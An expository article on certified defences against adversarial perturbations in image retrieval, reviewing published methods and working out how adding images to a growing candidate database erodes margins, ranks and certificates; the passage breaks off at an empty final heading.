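# Certified robustness in image retrieval when the candidate database keeps growing

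## How image search works, how it is attacked, and what a certificate promises

Image retrieval means finding the images in a large collection that most resemble a given image. Its uses include shopping recommendation, medical image search and person re-identification, which means finding the same person in pictures from different cameras. Modern systems rely on neural networks, and a deliberate change to an image, too faint for a person to notice, can make them return the wrong results. *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) gave the first retrieval method with a mathematical proof that changes below a computed size cannot make the top result wrong. *Certified Defense for Content Based Image Retrieval* (Kakizaki, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2023) extended the idea to results further down the list. Both proofs apply to one fixed collection, but collections in use keep growing, and there is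 very little direct evidence on how growth affects the guarantees.

### One search, from photo to ranked list

A customer of an imaginary furniture shop photographs an armchair in a café and uploads the picture to search the shop's 50,000 product photos. The uploaded picture is the query, and the product photos are the candidate database, or gallery. A neural network called the encoder turns the query into a list of, say, 128 numbers. This list is the embedding, which can be treated as a point in 128-dimensional space. The shop has already run every product photo through the same encoder, so the search consists of measuring the distance from the query's point to each stored point and sorting the photos by distance.

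Training makes the distances meaningful. A common method uses triplets, each made up of a photo, a second photo of the same class, and a third of a different class. It adjusts the encoder until the first photo is closer to the second than to the third by a set gap. The shop then applies the encoder to products outside the training data, expecting the distances to remain meaningful.

Suppose the shop's own photo of the café armchair lies at distance 0.40 from the query, a lookalike from another maker at 0.46, and a dining chair at 0.61. The right product comes first, with a margin of 0.06, which is the distance to the nearest wrong candidate minus the distance to the nearest right one. Another customer searches for a lamp and finds the right one in third place, behind two wrong ones. Recall@K is the share of test queries with at least one right match among the K nearest candidates, where a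 right match usually means a candidate with the same class label as the query. The armchair search counts towards Recall@1, but the lamp search counts only when K is at least 3. If 720 of 1,000 test queries have a right match in first place, Recall@1 is 72%. This score depends on the database as well as the encoder and the queries, so the same encoder can score differently on the same queries when the competing candidates change.

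### Query attacks and candidate attacks

In a query attack, the attacker alters the image submitted to the search. Someone who wants to use a photographer's picture without credit might alter it so that an attribution service no longer finds the original. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes this case and notes that the attacker needs no access to the stored images. The attacker only has to push the altered picture's embedding as far as possible from the original's. An attacker who knows more about the database can also try to raise or lower the rank of particular candidates.

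A candidate attack changes an image in the database instead of the query. For example, a seller on a furniture marketplace could subtly alter the photo of a cheap chair, in a way customers can't see, so that it ranks higher when they search with pictures of a famous designer chair. The attacker needs a way to add an image to the database, and a marketplace that accepts uploads provides one. Some of the new images in such a database may therefore come from attackers.

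Undefended systems are vulnerable to these methods. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked eight perceptual hashes, which are compact encodings for recognising near-copies of known images. The altered query escaped its match in 98.6% of cases on average when the attacker knew the network and could compute with it, and in 20.6% when the attacker lacked that knowledge.

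### From tested defences to certified ones

The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which means generating attacked images and adding them to the training data. But this prepares the network only for the attacks its designers thought of. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how this played out for image classifiers. Adversarial training stopped single-step attacks, so attackers moved to multi-step ones. A new defence called defensive distillation countered those, and attackers broke that too. Retrieval has the same problem. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (2025) describes the possible attack strategies as "too diverse to enumerate during training".

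In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the difference for perceptual hashes. They trained one hash adversarially and another with a method designed to make proofs possible, both against changes with a limit on how far each pixel value may move. They then attacked both hashes with changes limited in total size instead. On photographs from the COCO dataset, they evaded the adversarially trained hash in 68.8% of attempts and the other in about 1%. For the kind of change used in training, at the largest size they checked, they could prove safety for 0.01% of images with the adversarially trained hash and for all images with the other.

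A certificate is a proof that, for one query and one candidate database, no change up to a stated size alters the result beyond a stated tolerance, whatever method an attacker uses to find that change. The certified radius is the largest size for which the proof succeeds. Certified recall is the share of test queries that return a right match and have a certificate at a given radius. A query without a certificate may still be safe, because the available methods check a condition that is sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary.

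A certificate also doesn't show that the result is correct. Cullen and colleagues point out that it bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, but the present answer may already be wrong or the product of an attack. Sun and colleagues tested eight hashes with their defence. One had a mean certified radius of about 0.30, as good as any of the others, and no attack on it succeeded, but it also declared a match for 100% of unrelated image pairs. This is why certified recall requires a correct match as well as a proof. These certificates also rarely cover rotations, crops and other ordinary edits, because such edits usually change the image by more than the stated size.

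### Two ways to obtain the proof

Randomized smoothing replaces the network's output for an image with an average over many copies of it, each with fresh random noise. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the distribution of noisy copies still overlaps heavily with the original one, so the two averages cannot differ by much, however erratic the network is. For a classifier, if at least a share p of the noisy copies (more than half) receive the same label, that label keeps its majority under every change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this limit, called the certified radius, is 0.64. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly moves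 each value by less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps. Since the true p is unknown, a program estimates it from a finite sample and uses a cautious lower bound. The certificate then holds with a stated probability, such as 99%, and the program abstains if the bound is not above one half. The method works with almost any network but needs many runs. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses for Content-Based Image Retrieval* (Kakizaki, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2025) used 100,000 noise samples.

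Interval bound propagation uses no randomness. It starts from the range within which an attacker may move each pixel and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each unit of the network can then take. Suppose a unit computes twice one pixel minus another, the pixels are 0.5 and 0.4, and each may move by 0.1. The output is 0.6 for the unaltered image and must lie between 0.3 and 0.9 for any permitted alteration. Repeating this up to the last layer gives a box that contains the embedding of every permitted alteration of the image. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. But the box is often far too large, because the calculation combines worst cases that no single image could produce together. In their experiments, Kakizaki and colleagues could not certify a single case with conventionally trained encoders. Training that keeps the boxes tight made the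 method work on images of 28 by 28 and 32 by 32 pixels, but not on images of 224 by 224.

### Four changes that are easy to confuse

Growth means adding images of any kind to the database. In the simplest case, the furniture shop adds 5,000 armchairs, photographed in the same studio as the rest. The encoder works as well on these images as on the earlier ones, and the embedding of the customer's café photo stays the same. The only change is that more images compete for the top ranks.

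If the shop starts to sell jewellery, it adds images of a new kind, and a domain gap opens between the images the encoder was trained on and those it now handles. *Beyond Seen Bounds* (2026) distinguishes unseen categories within a familiar domain, such as lamps in studio photographs after training on chairs in studio photographs, from an unseen domain, such as drawings. According to the paper, earlier research on learned distances dealt only with unseen categories, and models that do well in the familiar domain get much worse outside it. This finding is about ordinary accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence about certificates.

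Queries can change while the database stays the same, for instance when customers start uploading dark phone pictures or screenshots. The effect on retrieval can be large. In one set of tests in *Toward Robust and Harmonious Adaptation for Cross-modal Retrieval* (2025), an image-and-text model called BLIP scored between 54 and 57 with reworded sentences but between 9 and 31 with errors in individual characters. Other tests in the paper change the queries and the stored items together. In a real collection, both may also change gradually over the years, which is called content drift.

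A new encoder is the most drastic change. It moves every embedding, so the shop has to recompute them all, and no proof about the old encoder applies to the new one. A growing database can also be the reason for a new encoder. Kakizaki and colleagues propose fine-tuning an encoder to a given set of candidate images to tighten the bounds. Once the shop adds products, it has to choose between an encoder tuned to an outdated set and a new encoder with no certificates yet.

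A real expansion combines these changes. The jewellery line brings more images, a new kind of image and, soon, customers who search for rings. If certified recall fell afterwards, we could not tell from the fall alone which changes caused it.

### The problem as stated in 2025

In Section 7 of their January 2025 article, Kakizaki and colleagues list testing the defences in real systems as one direction for future research. They write that in such systems the domain gap between training and evaluation data often widens because new images, such as new products in image-based product search, frequently join the candidates. The effect on the performance of their defences "remains largely unexplored". Their own experiments could not show this effect, because on the three small datasets they drew 1,000 queries and 1,000 candidates from the test portion of the same dataset that supplied the training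 images. The set of candidates therefore did not grow, and there was little domain gap. They also describe the harm only in terms of the gap. They do not address the possibility that adding 5,000 more armchairs to a catalogue that already has them could crowd the right answer without widening the gap.

Searches for later work, including papers that cite the article, turned up only indirect evidence about the effect. They found no measurement of it, though they may have missed one.

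The closest work is *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which certifies searches that start from an image and look for the matching caption in a fixed set. With the same encoder, SigLIP 2, and the same noise level, the average certified radius was 1.14 for sorting ImageNet pictures into classes but only 0.10 for finding the top caption on COCO. Xia and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to crowding: many captions mean nearly the same thing, so the nearest wrong one lies close to the right one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a fuller database, because the two tasks differ in other ways. The ImageNet test covered 50 classes and used class representatives fitted to training data, while the caption search had no such fitting. The add-on that makes the encoder steadier under noise had also been trained on ImageNet pictures from those same 50 classes, so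 the COCO test also involves a domain gap.

The work on perceptual hashes is less closely related. Yang and colleagues certify the kind of matching used to screen uploads against a database of known illicit images, and they train and check each model on separate parts of the same datasets. Sun and colleagues certify the decision "match" or "no match" for one query and one stored reference. Their proof doesn't involve ranking, so it doesn't have to account for competing entries in the database.

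### Whether a certificate still applies, and how many queries qualify

Suppose the furniture shop ran 1,000 test queries in January, certified 600 of them, and by March has added 5,000 products. One question is whether the 600 certificates apply to the March database. Under the definition Kakizaki and colleagues use, a certificate applies to a specific query, candidate and whole candidate set. A January certificate therefore stays true of the January database, but applying it to the March database requires a further argument. The other question is how many of the 1,000 queries the shop could certify if it reran the whole procedure on the March database.

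The answers can differ. The shop may have no grounds to rely on any of its 600 certificates until it has checked the new images, and a fresh run may then show that 590 of those queries still qualify. Or all 600 certificates may still apply, because none of the new products is near the old queries, while hardly any search for a ring can get a certificate.

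## The certified defences for image retrieval and how they were tested

A certificate for a search compares the furthest an attacker can move the query's embedding, using a change of the permitted size, with the distance it must move before the result changes. The encoder and the smoothing determine the first distance, and the stored images help determine the second. The published methods differ in how they bound each distance and in which result they protect. Their tests all used fixed databases, so the results are direct evidence about certified retrieval but only indirect evidence about the effect of database growth.

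### RetrievalGuard: a certificate for the first result

Wu and colleagues start from the margin d, which is 0.06 in the café search, where the right armchair is at distance 0.40 and the lookalike at 0.46. Suppose an attacker shifts the query's embedding by 0.02. By the triangle inequality, no distance from the query can change by more than 0.02, so the armchair is now at most 0.42 away and the lookalike at least 0.44, and the armchair still comes first. In general, the first result stays right whenever the shift is smaller than d/2, because the distance to the right candidate grows by less than d/2 and the distance to every wrong one shrinks by less than d/2. Another image of the right class may take first place, but this still counts as correct because Recall@1 only requires a right match.

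The remaining problem is to limit the shift. An ordinary network offers no useful limit, so RetrievalGuard applies randomized smoothing to the embedding, with noise of standard deviation σ. If F is the greatest length an embedding can have, a change of size s to the image moves the smoothed embedding by at most 2F(2Φ(s/(2σ)) − 1), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Wu and colleagues give a simple one-dimensional encoder that reaches this limit exactly, so no smaller limit can hold for all encoders. Setting the limit equal to d/2 and solving for s gives the certified radius:

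r = 2σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + d/(8F))

Here d is the margin between smoothed embeddings, so a program has to average noisy copies of the stored images as well as of the query. The encoder in the experiments scales every embedding to length 1, which makes F equal to 1. With σ = 1, a margin of 0.5 then gives a radius of 0.31, and the armchair's margin of 0.06 gives 0.04. Two embeddings of length at most 1 can be at most 2 apart, so d is at most 2 and the radius is at most 1.35σ, however good the encoder is. More noise gives a larger radius for the same margin, but it also tends to shrink the margin by blurring the differences between images.

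A computer can only estimate the averages from a finite number n of noisy copies. To allow for the error, Wu and colleagues subtract 4√(8F² ln(4(k+1)/η)/(3n)) from the estimated margin, where k is the number of dimensions of the embedding and η is the accepted probability of error. If the result is zero or negative, the method abstains. With their settings of 128 dimensions and a 1% error probability, the deduction is 0.22 for 10,000 copies, 0.07 for 100,000 and 0.02 for a million. With 100,000 copies, the method would therefore abstain on the armchair search, even though the right armchair comes first.

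The main test used Online Products, a dataset of 120,053 product photos. Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a common type of encoder, on 11,318 classes and tested it on 1,000 others. The dataset has about five photos per class, so the test used a little over 5,000 images. Processing 100,000 noisy copies of one image took about 3 minutes on a Tesla P40 graphics card. At that speed, a single card would take more than three months to process the furniture shop's 50,000 product photos.

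At σ = 1, the method abstained on 14% of the test images with 10,000 copies and on about 4% with 100,000. In all these cases, the estimated margin was positive but smaller than the deduction. This suggests that about 4% of the images had a positive margin below 0.07, and another 10% had one between 0.07 and 0.22. One new lookalike at the wrong distance could reduce a margin of that size to zero.

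Certified recall rose considerably between 1,000 and 100,000 copies, but going to 1,000,000 added little. The accepted error probability had little effect because the deduction depends only on its logarithm. Embeddings with more dimensions did better, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra dimensions let the encoder place unlike images farther apart.

Training on noisy images helped at every noise level. At σ = 1, for example, the standard deviation of the noise equals the whole range from black to white, so an encoder trained only on clean photos can recognise little in the noisy copies. Low noise gave high recall at small radii but did not allow large ones, while higher noise allowed larger radii but reduced recall. Wu and colleagues also ran tests on CUB200, with 11,788 photos of 200 bird species, and CARS196, with 16,185 photos of 196 car models, training on the first half of the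 classes in each dataset and testing on the second.

### Certifying a rank

RetrievalGuard covers only the first result, but a shopper usually looks at a whole page of results. Kakizaki and colleagues therefore certify the rank of a chosen candidate to within a tolerance α. No change to the query up to the stated size can move the candidate more than α places in either direction.

The proof requires the smallest and largest distances an attack could produce for each candidate. Suppose the armchair's distance can range from 0.36 to 0.44 and the lookalike's from 0.42 to 0.50, while every other product stays at least 0.55 away. Because the first two ranges overlap, the lookalike might overtake the armchair, but none of the other 49,998 products can. The worst possible rank is the size of the database minus the number of candidates that certainly stay farther away, which is 50,000 − 49,998 =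 2. The best possible rank is one more than the number of candidates that certainly stay nearer, which is 1. Since the armchair starts in first place, the certificate holds for α = 1 but not for α = 0.

The certificate against candidate attacks uses the same comparison of ranges. It assumes an attacker who can alter every stored image at once, each by up to the stated size.

In their experiments, Kakizaki and colleagues look for a right candidate among the K nearest. If its rank is R, they ask for a certificate with tolerance K − R, which guarantees that it stays among the K nearest. This is stricter than RetrievalGuard's condition because the certificate covers one particular image. If the shop has two photos of the right armchair and an attack might swap them, neither photo can get a certificate for first place, although either would satisfy the customer. The condition also limits harmless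 improvements in rank. When K is 50, a candidate in 45th place has a tolerance of 5, so it fails if an attack might lift it to 30th place. The two methods' certified recall is therefore not directly comparable, even at K = 1.

### Interval bounds on small images

The deterministic version of the rank certificate uses interval bound propagation, which produces a box that contains the embedding of every permitted alteration of the image. The distance from a stored embedding to the altered image's embedding must therefore lie between its distances to the nearest and farthest points of the box. In two dimensions, suppose the box runs from 0.3 to 0.9 horizontally and from 0.1 to 0.2 vertically, and the stored embedding is (0.5, 0.6). The nearest point of the box is 0.40 away and the farthest is 0.64 away, so the distance stays within that range for every permitted alteration.

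Kakizaki and colleagues developed two training methods to make the boxes small enough for certificates. The first, tightly bounding training, adds a penalty to the usual triplet objective. The penalty is the gap between two training images' actual distance and the box's bounds on it. The penalty's weight rises gradually to one half while the permitted pixel change grows from zero to its target.

The second method fine-tunes a trained encoder to a given candidate database. It adjusts the encoder to tighten the bounds on the distance between pairs of stored images, while a second loss term keeps each embedding close to its original position. The method needs no class labels, but because it trains on the candidates, it ties the encoder to a particular database more closely than the other methods do.

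Kakizaki and colleagues tested the first method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes. They let each pixel's brightness change by up to a tenth of its range. Certified recall against query attacks was 0.11 at K = 1, 0.44 at K = 50 and 0.71 at K = 300. When they doubled the permitted change, these figures fell to 0.02, 0.20 and 0.45. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photos, certified recall at the same values of K was 0.02, 0.18 and 0.48 when each pixel could change by up to two brightness steps out of 255.

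An adversarially trained encoder withstood actual query attacks better than one given tightly bounding training. On Fashion-MNIST with the larger change, it kept a right match in first place for 74% of queries, compared with 59% for the other encoder, but its certified recall was zero. The simulated attacks only tried to promote one randomly chosen wrong image, which need not push every right image out of the top 50 or the top 300. A certificate covers attacks with any aim, so the choice of attack may explain part of the gap between tested and certified recall.

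Kakizaki and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning to the candidates improves certified recall, but the figures for CIFAR10 and Fashion-MNIST are less clear. On CIFAR10, certified recall against candidate attacks at K = 300 rose from 0.58 to 0.70 for the smaller of two changes and from 0.38 to 0.48 for the slightly larger one. On Fashion-MNIST, it stayed at 0.94 for the smaller change and fell from 0.64 to 0.62 for the larger one. Against query attacks, fine-tuning changed certified recall by at most 0.03 on either dataset.

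The deterministic version failed on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. When Kakizaki and colleagues trained a deeper VGG network on the bird photos, it gave every test image the same embedding, which made it useless for search. They explain that interval bounds become very loose in deep networks, which makes the penalty extremely large. Giving all images the same embedding avoids the penalty entirely, because every distance and every bound on it is then zero.

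### Smoothed distances on larger photographs

For these photographs, Kakizaki and colleagues used randomized smoothing. They smooth the distance between two images, whereas RetrievalGuard smooths the embeddings. They add noise to the query many times and average half the distance between the noisy query's embedding and the candidate's. With embeddings of length 1, this average v lies between 0 and 1. A change of size ε to the query cannot move v outside the range from Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) − ε/σ) to Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) + ε/σ).

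To allow for sampling error, the program widens each estimate by t = √(ln(2|C|/β)/(2N)) in both directions, where |C| is the number of candidates, N the number of noisy copies and β the accepted probability of error. The formula includes |C| because all the estimates have to be right at the same time.

Suppose the armchair's 0.40 and the lookalike's 0.46 are smoothed distances, with σ = 1, 100,000 noisy copies and a 1% error probability. With 50,000 candidates, t is 0.009. For changes of size 0.01, the certified upper limit on the armchair's distance is 0.413 and the certified lower limit on the lookalike's is 0.447, so the armchair is certified for first place. For changes of size 0.1, the limits become 0.448 and 0.412, and the certificate fails because the two ranges overlap.

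A defence against query attacks needs noisy copies of only the query, and the same copies can be used for every candidate. With 1,000 candidates and 100,000 copies, this takes 101,000 runs of the network per query. A defence against candidate attacks needs separate noisy copies of each candidate, which raises the total to 100,000,001 runs.

Kakizaki and colleagues tested this version on the bird and car photos and on Online Products, again with ResNet50. Each test used 100 queries and 1,000 candidates from classes outside the training data. The table gives recall at K = 1, 50 and 300, in that order. The certified figures are for query attacks and encoders trained on noisy images with σ = 1.

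| Dataset | Ordinary recall, no smoothing | Certified, size 0.01, 100,000 copies | Certified, size 0.01, 1,000,000 copies | Certified, size 0.05, 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.45 / 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.02 / 0.25 / 0.65 | 0.03 / 0.40 / 0.82 | 0.01 / 0.19 / 0.54 |
| Cars | 0.56 / 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.00 / 0.20 / 0.44 | 0.03 / 0.30 / 0.72 | 0.00 / 0.15 / 0.40 |
| Online Products | 0.75 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.24 / 0.42 | 0.07 / 0.33 / 0.61 | 0.01 / 0.09 / 0.27 |

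Much of the loss occurs before any attack. With 100,000 copies, the method could guarantee recall of 0.03 at K = 1 and 0.42 at K = 50 for unaltered queries on the bird photos. Reducing σ to 0.1 raised these figures to 0.14 and 0.88. But at this noise level, certified recall for attacks of size 0.05 was zero on all three datasets, even at K = 300.

The certified changes are also very small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, each normally stored in steps of 1/255. A total change of 0.01 allows six of these values to move by one step each, and 0.05 allows 162. A faint pattern that an attacker spreads across the whole picture far exceeds these limits.

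The results at K = 50 and K = 300 look better than they are. The bird test has 100 classes, so if the selection was random, about ten of the 1,000 candidates match any given query. A system that ignored the query and always returned the same randomly ordered list would have a correct match in the top 300 for about 95% of queries and in the top 50 for about 40%. All of these results would count as certified because the list never changes. With a million noisy copies, the tested system reached 82% at K = 300 and 40% at K = 50. It did better than the fixed list only at K = 1, and only slightly, with 3% against 1%. Certified recall for long lists therefore means little unless the system also does well on short ones.

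### Searches that involve text

In composed image retrieval, a customer searches with a picture and a text describing how the desired item differs, such as a photo of a chair and "the same chair in green leather". *Optimizing Certified Radius of Zero-shot Composed Image Retrieval via Text Guidance* (2026) presents a certificate for such searches against changes to the picture. "Zero-shot" means that the encoders have not been trained on the target data. The system adds the embeddings of the picture and the text and compares the sum with the candidates.

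The certificate uses the fact that the attacker can alter the picture but not the text. As in RetrievalGuard, the picture's embedding may move by half the margin between the right candidate and its competitor. The text adds w/8 to this allowance, where w is the squared distance from the text's embedding to the competitor minus the squared distance to the right candidate. In the armchair example, half the picture's margin is 0.03. If the text's embedding lies 1.20 from the right chair and 1.30 from the lookalike, w is 0.25 and the text adds 0.031, which roughly doubles the permitted shift. The calculation assumes that the text favours the right candidate, and a vague text would add very little.

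With 10,000 noisy copies, the method abstained in about 38% of cases, meaning it found the target but could not certify it. The share fell to 24% with 25,000 copies, 17% with 50,000 and 13% with 75,000. RetrievalGuard's rate was 14% with 10,000 copies, but it was tested on different data with a different encoder, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better. For a larger model, GME-Qwen2-VL 2B, the researchers used only 1,000 copies to keep the time per query to about a minute.

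This method adjusts the noise for each picture so that the noisy copies fit the text better, which means the standard smoothing proof may not apply. That proof assumes that the noise has the same distribution around the original picture and the altered one. Because the adjustment is calculated from the picture, an attack could change it, and the proof would have to cover that change too.

Xia and colleagues certify searches that start from a picture and look for its caption. They measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Let a be the picture's similarity to the top caption, b its similarity to a competing caption, and ρ the similarity between the two captions. The competitor cannot overtake as long as the altered picture's embedding keeps a similarity to the original of more than

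γ = √(1 − (a − b)²/(2(1 − ρ)))

The competitor with the highest γ determines the certified radius, which is σ(Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2)). S measures how steady the encoder is under noise. It equals (1 + s)/2, where s is the average similarity between the noisy copies and the clean picture, so it is 1 if noise leaves the embedding unchanged. The radius is positive only if s is greater than γ. If a exceeds b by 0.05 and the two captions have a similarity of 0.8, γ is 0.997, so even a small change in the embedding under noise rules out a certificate.

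Few encoders are that steady, so Xia and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged and add two small networks, one that removes noise from the picture and one that corrects the embedding. They tested the system on COCO's standard 5,000-image test set. Without smoothing, the encoder SigLIP 2 ranked a correct caption first for 67.7% of pictures. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 lowered this to 60.1%, and they could certify 27.3% of pictures at size 0.125 and 16.0% at size 0.5. Raising σ to 0.5 lowered the three figures to 43.9%, 13.0% and 7.1%. Reducing σ to 0.125 raised the first two to 65.4% and 32.4%, but no pictures could be certified at size 0.5.

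Counting a correct caption anywhere in the top five as a success raised ordinary accuracy by ten percentage points, to 77.9%. But at σ = 0.25, it raised the certified share by only 2.5 points at size 0.125 and 0.4 points at size 0.5. The longer list did little for pictures whose captions were too close together to certify.

These percentages may be slightly too high. In a separate comparison on ImageNet, Xia and colleagues used a cautious lower bound on the sampled estimate for standard randomized smoothing. For their own method, they describe a calculation from the score S, estimated from 10,000 noisy copies. If they did not allow for sampling error in S, some of the certified radii are larger than the samples justify.

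### How the test databases differ from a growing one

Kakizaki and colleagues tested larger photographs with 100 queries per dataset, so a single query changes certified recall by 0.01. At a certified recall of 0.65, the choice of queries alone gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.09. A difference of 0.05 between this database and another with its own sample of queries would therefore be indistinguishable from chance. The tests also used only one selection of 1,000 candidates, and the published figures do not show how much the result would vary with another.

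For Online Products, Kakizaki and colleagues write that they chose queries and candidates at random from the 60,501 test images, which include about five per product. A plain random choice of 1,000 candidates would leave most queries without a correct match. Yet ordinary recall was 1.00 at K = 50, so all or nearly all queries had a match, and the selection must have favoured matching images in some way. The selection method matters because the number of correct candidates and close competitors strongly affects how many queries can get a certificate.

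All the tests on birds, cars and products used classes absent from the encoder's training data. This is reasonably similar to a furniture shop adding new chairs to its range. But the new classes came from the same dataset, with the same kinds of objects and photographs, so the tests don't cover a change as large as the shop starting to sell jewellery. The tests on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10 are easier still, because the same ten classes appear in training and testing. Each query in those tests has about 100 correct matches among 1,000 candidates, while a customer who wants a particular armchair may have only one among 50,000 products.

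Kakizaki and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on a set of candidates and then measured certified recall on that same set. They did not test the fine-tuned encoder on candidates added later, so the improvement on CIFAR10 may apply only to the images used for fine-tuning.

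## What adding images does to a certificate

The published certificates apply to fixed databases, but their formulas also show exactly what adding an image can do to a certificate. This section derives the consequences for margins, ranks and sampling error from those formulas; they are not findings of the papers. How often these effects occur depends on the images, and nobody appears to have measured that on a certified system.

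### Margins and radii

The margin depends only on the nearest right and nearest wrong images, so adding a wrong image can shrink it or leave it unchanged, and adding a right image can enlarge it or leave it unchanged. In the café search, the right armchair is at distance 0.40 and the lookalike at 0.46, which gives a margin of 0.06. A new wrong chair at 0.50 changes nothing, because the lookalike is nearer. One at 0.43 would halve the margin to 0.03, and one at 0.38 would become the top result. If a second photo of the right armchair were added instead, at 0.35, the margin would rise to 0.11.

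The certified radius rises and falls with the margin. Suppose another customer searches with a picture of a bookcase, and the right product is at distance 0.50 and the nearest wrong one at 0.90. The margin is 0.40, and with σ = 1 and F = 1, the formula of Wu and colleagues gives a certified radius of 0.25. If the shop then adds a near-duplicate from another maker at distance 0.60, the margin falls to 0.10 and the radius to 0.06.

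Sampling error makes the loss steeper. With 100,000 noisy copies, the method deducts about 0.068 from each estimated margin. This reduces the old margin from 0.4 to 0.332 and the new one from 0.1 to 0.032, so the radius falls from 0.21 to 0.02. If the near-duplicate were at 0.56, the estimated margin would be 0.06, which is less than the deduction, and the method would abstain even though the right bookcase still came first.

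More noisy copies can reverse an abstention, but the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. A margin of 0.10 requires about 46,000 copies of each image, 0.06 requires 129,000 and 0.01 requires 4.6 million. At the speed Wu and colleagues report, processing 4.6 million copies takes more than two hours per image.

An operator who wants a fixed radius can tolerate some shrinkage. A radius of 0.1 requires a margin of 0.16, or 0.23 including the deduction. For the bookcase, the certificate at that radius holds however many wrong products the shop adds beyond a distance of 0.73, but a single wrong image closer than that ends it.

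New correct images help only if the certificate accepts any correct match, as RetrievalGuard's does. The rank certificate of Kakizaki and colleagues protects one particular image, so a second photo of the same armchair counts as a competitor. The caption certificate of Xia and colleagues likewise treats every other caption as a competitor. In the earlier caption example, the altered picture's embedding had to keep a similarity of more than 0.997 to the original's. If someone adds a paraphrase that trails the top caption by 0.02 and has a similarity of 0.9 to that caption, the required similarity rises to 0.999, even if the paraphrase is correct.

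### What a new image costs in rank

In the earlier example, an attack could move the armchair's distance anywhere between 0.36 and 0.44. Only the lookalike's range overlapped the armchair's, so the worst possible rank was 2, which is the 50,000 candidates minus the 49,998 that certainly stay farther away. A new chair with a range of 0.43 to 0.51 also overlaps the armchair's range, so the worst rank becomes 50,001 − 49,998 = 3. A new product with a range of 0.60 to 0.68 certainly stays farther away, so it adds one to both numbers and the worst rank remains 3.

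Each new image whose distance range overlaps the target's adds one to the worst-case rank. An image that is certainly nearer than the target does too, but it also raises the actual rank by one. A zero-tolerance certificate for first place fails after one image of either kind is added.

When the results list is longer, an image can stay on it despite some additions. If the shop shows ten results and the armchair's worst rank is 2, the armchair stays on the page after up to eight such additions.

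### How many images, and of what kind

Let p be the probability that a new image overlaps the target's range or falls nearer. If the additions are independent, a zero-tolerance certificate for first place remains valid after M additions with probability (1 − p)^M. For p = 0.0001 and M = 10,000, that is 37%. The table shows how spare places change the result for the same p, counting only the risk that the target drops off the list.

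| Spare places | 1,000 additions | 10,000 additions | 50,000 additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 99.5% | 74% | 4% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 62% |

Adding images raises M, while a domain gap between the old and new images can raise or lower p. The formula separates these two effects, which occur together in a real expansion. When the furniture shop starts to sell jewellery, a photo of a ring will probably land far from any armchair, so p is close to zero for the old armchair searches and even 50,000 rings may do no harm. A customer who searches for a ring may get much worse results, because an encoder trained on furniture was not trained to tell rings apart and may place them all close together. It may also scatter unfamiliar images among the chairs, which would raise p for the old searches as well.

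Allowing larger changes also widens the zone in which a new image ends the certificate, so more new images fall into it. In the earlier example with smoothed distances, a new image ends the armchair's certificate for changes of size 0.01 if its estimated distance is below about 0.426. For changes of size 0.1, the limit is about 0.497. The lookalike at 0.46 lies between these limits, so the armchair has the first certificate but not the second.

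With smoothed distances, the width of each range depends only on the distance, the size of the change, the noise and the sampling error, so a domain gap can affect a certificate only by changing the distances between images. With interval bounds, a domain gap may also make the boxes around unfamiliar images larger, because the training that keeps boxes small used particular kinds of images. This would affect searches with pictures of the new products and, in candidate attacks, the new products themselves.

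Neither assumption behind (1 − p)^M fits a real shop very well. First, p differs between queries. If half of the queries have p = 0 and half have p = 0.0002, the average is still 0.0001, but 57% of the certificates remain valid after 10,000 additions instead of 37%. Certificates for searches in crowded parts of the catalogue fail early, and then the losses slow down. Second, new products arrive in batches. If the 10,000 images come as 100 batches of 100 near-identical photos, and each batch either overlaps as a whole or not at all, 99% of the certificates remain valid. In the other 1%, the target gains 100 competitors at once, so the certificate fails even if it had a few spare places.

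If the M new wrong images are drawn at random from the same source as the n old ones, with no domain gap, we can calculate how often a query keeps its nearest wrong image without knowing p. Each of the n + M images is equally likely to be the nearest wrong one to a given query, so the nearest is an old one with probability n/(n + M). When the shop grows from 50,000 to 55,000 products, about 91% of queries keep the same nearest wrong image, so the additions can't shrink their margins. If the shop doubles in size, half of queries keep it. These figures are averages over all queries. Queries with certificates may keep theirs less often, because a wide margin depends partly on chance in what the shop stocked.

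Tests on fixed databases give a rough, indirect idea of how large p can be. In Kakizaki and colleagues' test on bird photos, with a million noisy copies and changes of size 0.01, 60% of queries had no correct match certified for the top 50 of 1,000 candidates. For most of these queries, more than 50 candidates probably overlapped the best-placed correct photo or lay nearer, which puts p at 0.05 or higher. Another 1,000 bird photos of the same kind would then add 50 or more to the worst-case rank. The few queries with a certificate for first place must have had a much smaller p, but finding no such candidate among 1,000 only suggests a value below about 0.003. At p = 0.003, roughly 230 additions would invalidate half of these certificates.

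### The statistical price of a larger database

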